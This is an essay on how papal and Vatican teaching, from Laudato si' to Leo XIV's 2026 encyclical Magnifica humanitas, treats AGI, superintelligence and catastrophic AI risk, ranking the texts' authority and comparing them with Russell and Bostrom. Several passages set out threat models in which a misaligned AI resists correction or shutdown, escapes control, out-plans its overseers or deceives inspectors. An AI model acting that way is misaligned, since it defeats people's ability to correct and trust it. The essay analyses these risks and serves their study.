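# How papal and Vatican teaching treats AGI, superintelligence and catastrophic AI risk

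## Which Vatican texts speak about advanced AI, and how much authority do they have?

The Catholic Church treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter for its social doctrine, the body of teaching on society, work, politics and peace that began with Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter), *Rerum Novarum*. Pope Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI and peace. A year later, the Dicasteries (Vatican departments) for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long doctrinal note on how machine intelligence differs from human intelligence.

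Francis's successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly with AI in mind. The International Theological Commission, in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), recalls his explanation that the Church had to respond to "another industrial revolution", as Leo XIII had responded to the factories. Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, in May 2026, and discussed it again in speeches and remarks that September and October.

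Catholics owe these texts different kinds of assent. Some are formal acts of teaching, one is the work of an advisory panel, and one is an in-flight conversation with reporters.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do any intellectual task that a human can do. Superintelligence means a system that far surpasses humans in nearly all such tasks. Vatican writers use the term AGI loosely. Early in *Antiqua et Nova*, the two dicasteries describe it as a single system that can work across every cognitive domain, which is close to the ordinary sense. Near the end, they describe it as a hypothetical AI that would "match or surpass human intelligence", which also covers superintelligence. The theologians' document *Quo vadis, humanitas?* defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI "capable of replacing all computational and operational aspects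 of human intelligence" through very high computing speed, as quoted in The Pillar's *‘Quo vadis, humanitas?’* (2026), a guide from a Catholic news site. This definition leaves out any other aspects of human intelligence.

A catastrophic risk is a danger of harm on the scale of whole societies or greater. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its future. The Vatican also uses this term more broadly. The dicasteries, reporting the worries of some AI researchers, apply "existential risk" to machines that might threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself". The loss of a region would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it, so only the threat to humanity itself is an existential risk in the strict sense.

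Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and values that people intend. Some researchers fear that companies will build superintelligent systems before anyone knows how to align them. They also fear that a system with the wrong aims would resist correction, because being switched off would stop it from achieving those aims. They argue that such a system could out-plan the people trying to stop it, so people might lose control for good, and humanity might die as a side effect of whatever the system was pursuing.

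Catholic commentators sometimes give "alignment" a more political meaning. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary that shares the encyclical's title, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) argues that the ethical alignment of machines is not enough if a handful of multinationals decide the ethics in closed laboratories. He asks whose morality goes into the machine, while researchers who fear extinction mostly ask whether engineers can reliably put any morality into it.

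### From encyclical to in-flight remark

The Magisterium is the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, exercised by the pope and the bishops, and the word also refers to what they teach. *Donum Veritatis*, an instruction from the Vatican's doctrinal office (Holy See, 1990), sets out how firmly Catholics must hold different kinds of teaching. When a council of the world's bishops, or a pope using his fullest authority, solemnly declares that God has revealed a doctrine, Catholics owe it the assent of faith. When the Magisterium proposes a truth "in a definitive way" because it is closely connected with revelation, they must firmly accept it. Most papal teaching falls into neither category and belongs to what theologians call the ordinary magisterium. Where such teaching is not meant to settle a question definitively, Catholics owe it a "religious submission of will and intellect", which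 the instruction describes as a real inner disposition, more than outward compliance.

No pope has defined a dogma about AI. All papal teaching on the subject is non-definitive, but the texts differ in authority in ways that matter.

*Magnifica humanitas* has the most authority of these texts. According to the Holy See Press Office's announcement of the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. It was published on 25 May. Spadaro calls the move from *Antiqua et Nova* to an encyclical a leap, from a document of Vatican departments to one with "the full magisterial weight of social teaching". He is right about the type of document, but the statements within it may differ in authority, since the Holy See tells readers to consider how far the Magisterium engages its authority in each act of teaching.

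*Antiqua et Nova* ranks a step lower because Francis approved it but did not issue it as his own letter. It still ranks well above an ordinary office paper. Under *Donum Veritatis*, documents that the doctrinal department issues with the pope's express approval share in his ordinary magisterium. The note meets that condition, since its closing lines record that Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. The heads and secretaries of both departments signed it on 28 January.

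*Quo vadis, humanitas?* looks more authoritative than it is. It appears on the Vatican's website, and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the doctrinal department and presides over the International Theological Commission, authorised publication on 9 February 2026 after obtaining Leo's approval. According to the preliminary note, the Commission's members also approved the text unanimously *in forma specifica*. The phrase refers here only to the members' vote, though in Vatican law it can describe a pope making a department's act his own.

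The Commission's statutes explain the phrase. In *Tredecim Anni*, John Paul II (1982) gave the body the task of studying important doctrinal problems to help the Magisterium. Its members are scholars, ordinarily no more than thirty, whom the pope appoints for five-year terms, and they submit their conclusions to him. They may publish a document that a majority has approved if the Apostolic See (the pope and his offices) has no difficulty with it. A text they have approved only in general terms can still be published, but as the personal work of its authors. The vote on *Quo vadis, humanitas?* therefore means that the Commission as a body is responsible for the wording. Under these rules, the pope's consent to publication may mean only that he had no objection.

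According to the encyclopedia entry *International Theological Commission*, the Commission has a consultative, not a deliberative, voice in the ordinary magisterium. The Commission's own older text, *The Ecclesiastical Magisterium and Theology*, defines the Magisterium as the teaching task of the bishops in communion with the pope, and treats theologians as a separate group. It is therefore a mistake to call the Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* magisterial, though its work can still be influential. The Pillar likens the Commission to an early warning system and points to its 2018 study of synodality, the practice of consultation and shared discernment in the Church, which was still a standard reference eight years later, after a synod on the subject had met in two sessions.

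Messages and speeches have no fixed place on this scale. *Donum Veritatis* offers three tests of a text's authority: what kind of document it is, how insistently the Magisterium repeats the teaching, and how the text expresses it. By those tests, the World Day of Peace message, which a pope writes every year for the whole world, outranks a greeting to a visiting group. Francis's 2024 message gained some authority when the two dicasteries cited it in *Antiqua et Nova*.

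Repetition matters just as much for Leo's speeches. Leo XIV (2026), in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, refers to at least seven numbered paragraphs of his encyclical in a talk about AI lasting only a few minutes. On those points the speech draws its authority from the encyclical, and the pope's selection shows which parts he wants scientists to hear. The next day Leo XIV (2026), in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, addressed UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, at its Paris headquarters. The Vatican's collection also has an official text of that speech.

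Leo's remarks to journalists at the end of the same journey have very little authority as teaching. The public knows them through news reports such as *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) in The Dialog, a diocesan newspaper in Delaware. They are still good evidence of what he thinks about warnings of disaster, perhaps better evidence than a text that officials helped to draft.

Statements by pontifical academies and individual advisers are not acts of the Magisterium unless the pope adopts them. The academies bring scholars together under the pope's patronage, and their members speak as experts. The difference in authority is easy to miss when the pope and experts speak at the same event. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that Leo spoke on 30 October 2026 to a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with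 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. Leo's address is a papal speech, but Russell and Tegmark's remarks there remain their own views. Leo thanked the participants for their "ideas and proposals" without adopting any of them.

Leo set up an Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence the day after he signed the encyclical. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the theologians' commission. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists four dicasteries and three pontifical academies as members. At their meeting on 17 June, they discussed sharing information, mapping existing projects and working on guidelines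 for the use of AI inside the Holy See. These are coordinating tasks, and the report mentions no power to issue doctrine.

The main Vatican texts on advanced AI are these, in order of date:

| Date | Text | Type | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Francis, message for the World Day of Peace | Papal message | Ordinary papal teaching, below an encyclical |
| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Doctrinal note of two dicasteries | Shares in the ordinary magisterium through Francis's express approval |
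| 4 March 2026 | *Quo vadis, humanitas?* | Study by the International Theological Commission | Advisory; not an act of the Magisterium |
| 15 May 2026 (publication 25 May) | *Magnifica humanitas* | Encyclical of Leo XIV | The weightiest of these texts; ordinary papal magisterium |
| 24 September 2026 | Leo XIV to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences | Papal speech | Modest; firmest where it repeats the encyclical |
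| 25 September 2026 | Leo XIV at UNESCO, Paris | Papal speech | Modest |
| End of the journey to France, 25–28 September 2026 | Leo XIV to journalists between Metz and Rome, in The Dialog | In-flight remark | Slight; evidence of the pope's thinking |
| 30 October 2026 | Leo XIV to the Vatican dialogue on the future of AI, in Catholic Culture | Papal speech | Modest |

### Moral principle and prudential judgement

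A document's rank only partly determines how much authority its statements have, because some can be much firmer than others. The Holy See conceded in *Donum Veritatis* that the Magisterium sometimes speaks on questions that involve both solid principles and "certain contingent and conjectural elements", and that often only time allows people to tell them apart.

A moral principle is a rule about what people must or must not do. A prudential judgement applies a principle to uncertain facts, and faithful Catholics who accept the principle may disagree about how to apply it. Francis's rule that no machine should ever choose to take a human life is a principle. Whether a particular treaty would keep such machines off the battlefield is a prudential question, because the answer depends on inspection, on what rival states do in secret, and on how easily an army could convert a civilian drone.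 The two dicasteries also make a prudential judgement when they call misuse by malicious people a more pressing concern than the theoretical risks of AI, since that comparison depends on facts that may change.

Forecasts about AI are even further from anything the Church could require people to believe. The Church claims infallibility in matters of faith and morals, and it can teach definitively on truths closely connected with revelation. Scripture and tradition do not establish whether or when anyone will build a superintelligent system. The evidence comes from computing power, algorithms, test results and the conduct of companies, which popes have to learn about from the same experts as everyone else. A Catholic who thinks human extinction from AI is likely and another who thinks it is close to impossible can profess the same faith, even though at least one of them has badly misjudged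 the evidence.

In a footnote to *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries write that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would still be "functional in nature", meaning that it would perform tasks without understanding them as a person does. This claim rests on the Church's philosophy of the human person and is not a forecast of when such a machine might exist or how capable it could be.

Catholics may not ignore a teaching just because it is prudential. The Holy See expects them, as a rule, to accept non-definitive teaching loyally, and rejects the idea that only infallible statements oblige anyone. It admits that on prudential matters bishops and their advisers have not always considered "every aspect or the entire complexity of a question", but denies that the Magisterium is habitually mistaken in such judgements. Word on Fire, an American Catholic media organisation, concludes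 that a Catholic can point out deficiencies in a magisterial text, especially on prudential matters, without denying the authority behind it.

Whether a sentence in a Vatican text teaches doctrine or makes a forecast affects how a theologian may respond to it. *Donum Veritatis* bars theologians from rejecting a non-definitive teaching solely because the opposite view seems more probable. This rule makes sense for doctrine, since Catholics believe that the Magisterium has divine help which private reasoning lacks. But it cannot sensibly extend to a forecast, which is only a judgement of probability.

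Catholics are also free to disagree with the documents' descriptions of the technology. *Antiqua et Nova* describes existing AI systems as typically "narrow", built for specific and limited functions, which was already a poor fit for the general-purpose chatbots of January 2025. But its statement that only a human person can be morally responsible does not depend on what machines can do in any given year.

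## What did the Vatican say about AGI and human extinction before the 2026 encyclical?

Before May 2026, popes and Vatican offices wrote only a few passages about AGI, human extinction or loss of control, mostly in documents about other subjects. The earliest relevant text, published eleven years before Leo's encyclical, is about the environment.

### Power without a guarantee

In *Laudato si’*, his encyclical on ecology, Francis (2015) wrote that nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and the knowledge of human DNA give "tremendous power". This power, he wrote in paragraph 104, belongs to people with the knowledge and, above all, the money to use these technologies, and it gives them dominance over the whole of humanity. He warned that humanity has never "had such power over itself" and that nothing ensures it will be used wisely. As evidence, he cited the atomic bombs of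 1945 and the technology that Nazism, Communism and other totalitarian regimes used to kill millions.

Francis's list does not include AI. In the next paragraph he wrote that people stand "naked and exposed" before their own growing power, without the means to control it. By control he meant self-restraint, which he thought would take a sound ethics, a culture and a spirituality able to set limits. The weapons in his examples did what their owners wanted, whereas people who fear losing control of an AI system worry that it will do something its owners did not want. Francis's diagnosis is still relevant to that fear, because companies that lack self-restraint are more likely to build systems they cannot control.

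Eight years later Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his World Day of Peace message for 2024, wrote that scientific and technical advances were giving people a vast range of options, some of which "may pose a risk to our survival". He was writing about technical progress in general, and his footnote cites paragraph 104, which mentions nuclear bombs. He turns to digital technology only in the next paragraph, where he speaks of "grave risks" and connects them with justice and harmony among peoples. He presumably thought AI might be among the options that endanger survival, since he opened a message about AI this way, but he did not say so.

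Most of the message concerns harms that had already begun, such as disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job losses. When Francis mentioned losing control, he meant people losing control of themselves through an "obsessive desire to control everything" and to overcome every limit by technical means. He also assumed that humans would keep setting machines' purposes, however efficient the machines became. Alignment researchers doubt this because a system can acquire an aim in training that nobody intended. Francis asked for human oversight of autonomous weapons and worried that terrorists might get hold of sophisticated arms. He urged governments to adopt a binding treaty on AI because of the technology's global scale, not because of any danger to the species.

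Less than seven weeks after signing that message, Francis wrote the sentence that sceptics of AI doom can most easily quote. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, Francis (2024) told readers first of all to "set aside catastrophic predictions and their numbing effects". A few lines earlier he had raised the question of "the future of the species homo sapiens". He seems to have meant what humans will become more than whether they will survive, because he immediately asked how people can "remain fully human".

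He objected that catastrophic predictions numb people, but he did not call them false or say which ones he meant. He then quoted the theologian Romano Guardini, who a century earlier had urged Christians to enter into technological change with openness but also with sensitivity to whatever in it was "destructive and inhumane". Later in the message he warned that generative AI "in the wrong hands could lead to disturbing scenarios", and he repeated his appeal for a treaty. The message therefore does not encourage complacency, but asking people to set predictions aside before anyone has weighed the evidence for them favours those who do not think a catastrophe likely.

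### Francis at the G7

Francis came closest to describing loss of control in June 2024, when he spoke in southern Italy to the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. His address, published in full with *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (Francis, 2024), starts from the familiar idea that AI is a tool whose effects depend on its use. He said that early humans used flint knives to cut hides and also to kill each other, and that nuclear fusion could produce clean energy or "reduce our planet to a pile of ashes".

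He then said that AI differs from a knife, which is controlled by whoever holds it, because AI can adapt to its task and, "if designed this way", can make choices independently of any person to reach its goal. He concluded that the good use of advanced AI would not be "fully under the control of either the users or the programmers". He thought this all the more true because AI programs would very probably soon communicate directly with one another to improve their performance.

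Popes rarely make technical forecasts, and this one was bold. Francis said that control would be incomplete, and he gave a mechanism that would weaken it further. But he concluded only that complex tools would shape human lives even more than simple ones had, such as the knife, which helped people survive the cold but also develop warfare. He did not go on to discuss human extinction or machines that resist correction. In the same address, he maintained that generative AI does not develop new concepts and only repeats what it finds in an appealing form. That view looks much less plausible now, and it may explain why he did not pursue the question of control further.

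The address contains a second, more emotional warning about control. Francis told the leaders that "we would condemn humanity to a future without hope" if people lost the ability to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines. In this scenario, people hand over their decisions, for convenience or under pressure, and cannot get them back, rather than machines seizing control. This became the Vatican's usual description of the danger. Francis's remedy was to protect "a space for proper human control" over what AI programs choose, beginning with a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

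Francis's messages to the two large gatherings of early 2025 were milder. In *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, sent to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Francis (2025) presented AI as a tool for cooperation that could bring peoples together. RTÉ's *Pope decries 'crisis of truth' in AI message to Davos forum* reported that he also asked political and business leaders to oversee its development closely, and warned that it could worsen a growing crisis of truth.

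### "Existential risk" in *Antiqua et Nova*

By then Francis had already approved *Antiqua et Nova*, which the two dicasteries issued five days after the Davos message. Paragraph 9 describes what people hope and fear from AGI. Some argue that it could one day reach superintelligence, or help to lengthen human life enormously through biotechnology. Others fear that these possibilities, "even if hypothetical, could one day eclipse the human person". Still others welcome the prospect. *Antiqua et Nova* does not say which group is right or whether anyone can build such a machine. It also does not explain "eclipse", which could mean either that humanity survives but is surpassed by more capable machines, or that the machines wipe it out.

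The footnote to this paragraph is less neutral. It identifies the main positions as those of the transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, and the posthumanists, who expect it to alter human identity until humanity may no longer count as human. It rejects both for treating the body as an obstacle. The footnote thus treats a dispute about superintelligence as a dispute about improving human beings. It does not mention researchers who have no complaint about the human body but fear that engineers will build a system they cannot correct.

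Her worry appears in paragraph 45, in a discussion of moral responsibility. The dicasteries write that AI systems sometimes follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct, but "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". They warn that as models become better at learning independently, the ability to keep control over them "may effectively diminish". They then ask what would keep such systems working "for the good of people and not against them".

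This is the alignment problem in almost the words a safety researcher would use. The dicasteries raise it themselves, rather than attributing it to worried experts, and they apply it to AI in general. It is perhaps the most important concession in the note, but they do not say how much control people might lose or what would follow. Nor do they explain how systems that always pursue the goals people give them could slip out of control. A safety researcher would answer that designers may specify a goal badly, or that a system may pursue a good one by terrible means. In the next paragraph the dicasteries return to the duties of developers, users and regulators, and ask for algorithms that are secure, transparent and robust.

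The phrase "existential risk" comes much later, in the part of the note on war. The argument runs through five paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What the dicasteries argue |
|---|---|
| 99 | Autonomous weapons make war easier to wage. They could multiply the instruments of war beyond human oversight and start an arms race, "with catastrophic consequences for human rights". |
| 100 | Weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention lack moral judgement. Francis has called for a ban on their use. |
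| 101 | It is "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some AI researchers therefore fear that "such technology" poses an "existential risk". The danger "demands serious attention". |
| 102 | The "theoretical risks of AI" deserve attention, but misuse by malicious individuals is the "more immediate and pressing concern". |
| 103 | Humanity could spiral into self-destruction, and must take a clear stand against technologies that inherently threaten life and dignity. |

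In paragraph 101, "such technology" refers to the killing machines in the first half of the sentence, so the dicasteries attach "existential risk" to increasingly destructive autonomous weapons. They do not attach it to AGI, which they discuss near the beginning of the note and again near the end, in a passage on idolatry. Most researchers who use the phrase have a wider fear, which includes an unarmed, misaligned system that a company built for ordinary office work. The dicasteries go some way towards this view, because they describe a technology with the potential "to act" in ways that threaten human survival, which goes beyond the danger of commanders misusing it.

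*Antiqua et Nova* attributes the concern to "some AI researchers", but itself judges that the danger demands serious attention. It supports this judgement with the Church's older teaching on weapons whose destructive power nobody can contain, and quotes the Second Vatican Council's call to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". By the end of January 2025, then, two Vatican departments had called existential risk from AI weapons a serious danger, in a document that the pope approved.

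Readers who want the Church to concentrate on present harms usually cite paragraph 102. There the dicasteries rank the risks by urgency, without saying which is more probable or would kill more people. They reason that AI's future capabilities are unpredictable, while past atrocities give clear warning of what people do with power. They are right about the past, since history offers abundant evidence of human malice and none of a hostile superintelligence. But if nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, nobody can be confident that the theoretical risks will stay theoretical for long, which is a reason to doubt the ranking.

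The note treats misuse as a serious danger. The footnote to paragraph 102 quotes Francis on terrorists and sophisticated weapons, and in the next paragraph the dicasteries recall John Paul II's warning in 2000 that humanity can turn the world into a garden or "reduce it to a pile of rubble". They are evidently still thinking about disasters on the largest scale, but they give more weight to those that people cause deliberately than to those that begin with the machine. Someone who fears that a terrorist group will use AI to make a plague could cite paragraph 102 in support.

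Two weeks after the note appeared, Francis wrote to President Emmanuel Macron for the AI Action Summit in Paris. Francis (2025) reminded him of the G7 speech's appeal for human control and warned that without it, AI could show its most "fearsome" side "by posing a threat to human dignity". He had approved the note, which mentions a threat to humanity's survival, but in his letter to a summit of governments he wrote of dignity instead. Dignity was the central idea of his teaching on technology, and a threat to it can be very grave without threatening human existence. Francis died that April.

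### Leo's first year

Leo XIV spoke about AI within days of his election in May 2025. When he explained his choice of name, in remarks the International Theological Commission later quoted, he said AI posed challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour" but did not mention human survival.

In July the new pope sent greetings to the AI for Good Summit, a United Nations conference in Geneva, in a letter that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, signed for him. The Catholic Herald's *Artificial Intelligence challenges ‘tranquility of order’* (2025) reported that Leo described humanity as "at a crossroads". He was referring to the "immense potential" of the digital revolution, not warning of doom. He listed seven areas that AI was transforming, with the military sixth, between governance and communication. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025) highlighted his point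 that users share responsibility for the ethical use of AI with the people who develop and manage it. Dividing responsibility this way makes sense for a tool, but it helps less with a system that neither makers nor users can control.

The theologians also quote Leo as insisting that nothing human creativity produces "should be used to undermine the dignity of others". They describe his position as "critical openness", with a warning about the harmful consequences of uncontrolled progress. In these remarks he spoke about AI much as Francis had in his letter to Paris, and did not revise the harder passages of the G7 speech and *Antiqua et Nova*. The text he allowed the theologians to publish in March 2026 was more speculative than anything in his own remarks.

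### The theologians on AGI

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* is mainly about human identity and the movements that want to transform it. News reports of its release led with other matters. *Vatican warns AI could lead to 'social control'* (2026), an AFP story carried by Malaysia's The Star, emphasized manipulation and the damage that digital life does to human relationships. The International Theological Commission devotes only a few paragraphs of the study to AGI, but says more about it than the dicasteries had in *Antiqua et Nova*.

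The Commission's definition of AGI rests on a computing speed that it expects to come from "the future development of quantum processors". Francis had made a similar connection at the G7, where he predicted that quantum computers would make algorithms even more sophisticated and so harder to understand. This is an odd condition for a definition, because the companies racing to build AGI train their models on conventional chips and could reach it without quantum processors.

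The Commission's theologians write that where people have "consciously weakened or abandoned" particular aspects of their own intelligence, AGI could have profound consequences "that risk escaping human control". They then describe a scenario that some people derive from this, in which AI is given the job of managing problems it created, which creates more problems and more dependence until the process becomes irreversible. They report, but do not adopt, some people's fatalistic view that this vicious circle is close to a law of nature.

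The condition concerns people, not the machine's capabilities or aims. Humans lose control because they have let their own faculties decline, which is the same surrender that Francis described to the G7. The Commission does not say this is the only way control might fail, but it does not discuss the possibility that most worries alignment researchers, which is that a system could outwit excellent engineers who have surrendered nothing and are watching it closely.

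The theologians contradict themselves on when AGI might arrive. In paragraph 41 they describe an "intense race" to get from self-improving AI systems to AGI and call the goal "still far off", but in the next sentence they decline to say whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation". The second position is more defensible. It also suits their purpose of using the idea of AGI to think about what is unique in human intelligence. The date hardly matters for that, though it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about AGI. The Commission says the people in the race pursue their goal "with great determination", but criticises them for sometimes lacking the caution that comes from recognising proper limits.

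The International Theological Commission discusses machines taking over the planet in a different part of the study, on popular culture. It observes that films and novels often express a fear that machines will evolve out of control and become "autonomous entities capable of determining the future and dominating the planet". It points out that cinema imagined epidemics long before Covid-19, and it thinks science fiction helps people notice hard questions early. But these paragraphs present the fear of machine takeover only as a theme of the popular imagination, and do not mention that some of the scientists who built the field hold the same fear on technical grounds.

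The Commission also mentions human extinction when it warns that transhumanism can lead people to divide humanity in two, with an enhanced and perhaps immortal class above a "primitive, pre-technological humanity ultimately doomed for extinction". It quotes a principle that resembles one from the philosopher Hans Jonas: people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". It complains that some technology enthusiasts treat this rule as a useless restriction. This principle is the part of the study that would best support an argument about AI and extinction, because it forbids risking the existence of future human beings, whatever the source of the danger, but the Commission applies it to human enhancement and not to AGI.

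In paragraph 63, the theologians fear that transhumanist ambitions could act as "a sort of mass distraction from humanity's most urgent problems" and draw money and energy away from people who are suffering now. They are criticizing people who dream of surpassing humanity, not those who warn that superintelligence could cause extinction, many of whom want to stop that dream from coming true. The argument about diverted resources could also apply to people who give such warnings, but the theologians do not make it.

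### The position in May 2026

The magazine Commonweal took the Commission's study as a likely sign of where papal teaching was going, and Leo signed his encyclical ten weeks after the study appeared. By then, Francis and the dicasteries had accepted that people may not keep full control of advanced AI, and the dicasteries had also accepted that AI weapons could threaten the survival of humanity. Nobody at the Vatican had combined the two concerns and considered a general-purpose system that escapes control in peacetime and kills on the scale of a world war. Francis's appeal for a treaty was broad enough to cover such a system, but he had asked governments to ban outright only the use of autonomous weapons.

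The dicasteries had ranked the theoretical risks of AI below deliberate misuse, for reasons that would weaken as the machines became more capable. Whether AGI is possible and how soon it might come remained open questions. The Vatican had not corrected Francis's advice to set catastrophic predictions aside, and the dicasteries had praised and quoted other parts of the same message in *Antiqua et Nova*. In early 2026, a drafter could have cited these texts as precedents for either a serious warning about superintelligence or a polite dismissal of such a warning.

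## Can a machine that does not understand still escape human control?

*Antiqua et Nova* says that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". This account of intelligence would have given the most support to a drafter who wanted to politely dismiss the risk of AI escaping human control. But a machine that cannot think might still outwit the people who made it. The two dicasteries that wrote the document never conclude otherwise, although some of their language invites readers to.

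### Functional intelligence

The dicasteries object that people use the word "intelligence" for two different things. When the computer scientist John McCarthy organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, he wanted machines to behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The Turing test applies the same standard, since a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. This standard considers only what a machine does, not how it does it. The dicasteries call this a functional view of intelligence and accept it as a description of what machines have, which is the ability to perform tasks without understanding, experience or conscience.

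They think human intelligence is something else. They take from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, a distinction between two ways in which a single mind works. *Ratio* is reasoning, which moves step by step towards a judgement. *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, and it has to come first because an argument needs something to start from. A human being's body and soul form a single nature, so people ordinarily learn through the senses, the emotions and the events of a particular life, and they learn with and from others. People also want the truth for its own sake, including truths that nobody can measure, and Christians believe that this desire leads in the end to God.

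An AI system has none of this background. It processes data that record other people's experiences, whereas a person can learn from "an illness, an embrace of reconciliation, and even a simple sunset". According to a footnote, machines can be said to think, provided this means "calculative thinking". In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo likewise teaches that AI systems imitate human intelligence but have no experience or conscience.

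This account is mainly meant to protect people. The dicasteries fear that anyone who equates intelligence with performance will start to value human beings by the work they can do. They name an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering among those who would be valued less. The fear has become more reasonable as machines have overtaken people at more kinds of work. But the account was meant to show that a patient in a coma has the same dignity as a mathematician, not to assess how much damage a machine could do.

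### Metaphysical, moral and empirical claims

The dicasteries make claims of three kinds, which need different sorts of evidence.

The dicasteries claim, as a matter of metaphysics, that machines do not understand anything. Functionalist philosophers disagree, because they think a system that did everything a mind does would be a mind. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle the matter, and none could count against the dicasteries' view, since they add that even an AGI which appeared truly intelligent would still be functional. No future machine could therefore disprove their view, but they also cannot use it to predict what such a machine will do, because it is compatible with any behaviour. If a machine could run a company or comfort a widow without understanding, it could presumably also deceive an inspector.

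The dicasteries hold that only people can be morally responsible. They write that only the human being, not the machine, is "truly a moral agent", someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. If an AI system poisoned a city's water, the guilt would fall on the people who built, sold or ran it. Whether they could have stopped it is a separate question, because something that bears no guilt can still get out of control, as a virus does in an epidemic.

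Later results have undermined some of the empirical claims about what machines can and cannot do. Francis told the G7 that generative AI does not develop new concepts. The dicasteries were more careful. They noted that AI can suggest solutions its programmers did not anticipate, but they still presented "surprising insights" as a mark of human intelligence and described human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming". In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. One found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that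 answers the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

A defender of the note could reply that machines should be expected to do well at mathematics, since the dicasteries say that AI is confined to "a logical-mathematical framework". That is fair, but this framework has turned out to include writing software, designing proteins and planning a cyberattack. The defender could also say that Claude proved its theorem without grasping it, and the proof itself could not refute this. But the theorem is true whether or not Claude understood it, and a cyberattack could likewise succeed whether or not the machine understood what it was doing.

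Some of the note's sentences can be read in two ways. The dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". This could mean that AI gives poor moral advice, which researchers can test and which may change with the next model. It could also mean that AI has no conscience, in which case even excellent advice would not disprove the claim. The word "currently" suggests the first reading, but the rest of the paragraph, which is about the moral formation people acquire over a lifetime, suggests the second.

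### Competence without consciousness

Safety researchers define intelligence in a way that the dicasteries would recognise as functional. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. "Wants" here implies no feelings. By this standard even the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a little intelligence, because it swims for longer when it senses more glucose. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". The dicasteries cite Aristotle's remark that all people naturally desire to know, while Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, cites Aristotle's view that people deliberate "not about ends, but about means".

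Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* for the Church Times, complained that it ignores the "spiritual intelligence that produced the visions of Hildegard and Dante". The dicasteries, which also quote Dante, would probably agree. But Russell was trying to predict what machines will do, and a machine's lack of spiritual intelligence is no reason to expect that it will be easy to control.

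Russell imagines an expert who reads a program's code and finds that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan that beats its opponent. Someone then tells the expert that the program will be conscious while it runs. The expert's prediction stays the same, because it came from the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters". By the same reasoning, an expert who learned that the program would never be conscious should be no less alarmed.

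Russell also says that no behaviour requires consciousness, a claim that is easier to dispute. Perhaps planning over long periods in an unfamiliar world requires real understanding, and machines without it will never become capable enough to defeat human opposition. If so, a machine that does not understand could not escape human control, but this is a hypothesis about performance and has to be judged by evidence. Machines beat the world champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2017, they have now done original work at the top level of mathematics, and no one has found such a limit. The dicasteries do not assume that one exists, and the International Theological Commission wrote, without supposing that AGI would understand anything, that it could have consequences beyond human control.

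Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is good and then do it. It might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Even then, he argues, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty people use to understand morality. Catholics believe that there are such facts and that people know them through conscience, and the Vatican teaches that machines have no conscience. Its account of AI therefore supports Bostrom's thesis and gives Catholics less reason than most people to expect that a superintelligent machine would become good by itself.

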